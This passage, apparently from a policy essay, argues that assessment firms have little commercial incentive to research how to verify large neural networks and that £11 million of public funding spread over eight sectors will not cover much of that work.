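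Assessors also need methods that work. An assessment firm can check whether a carmaker tested its pedestrian detector properly, but it has little commercial reason to spend years working out how to verify large neural networks, because its competitors could use the results too. Public funding is better suited to that research, but £11 million spread across eight industrial sectors will not pay for much of it.
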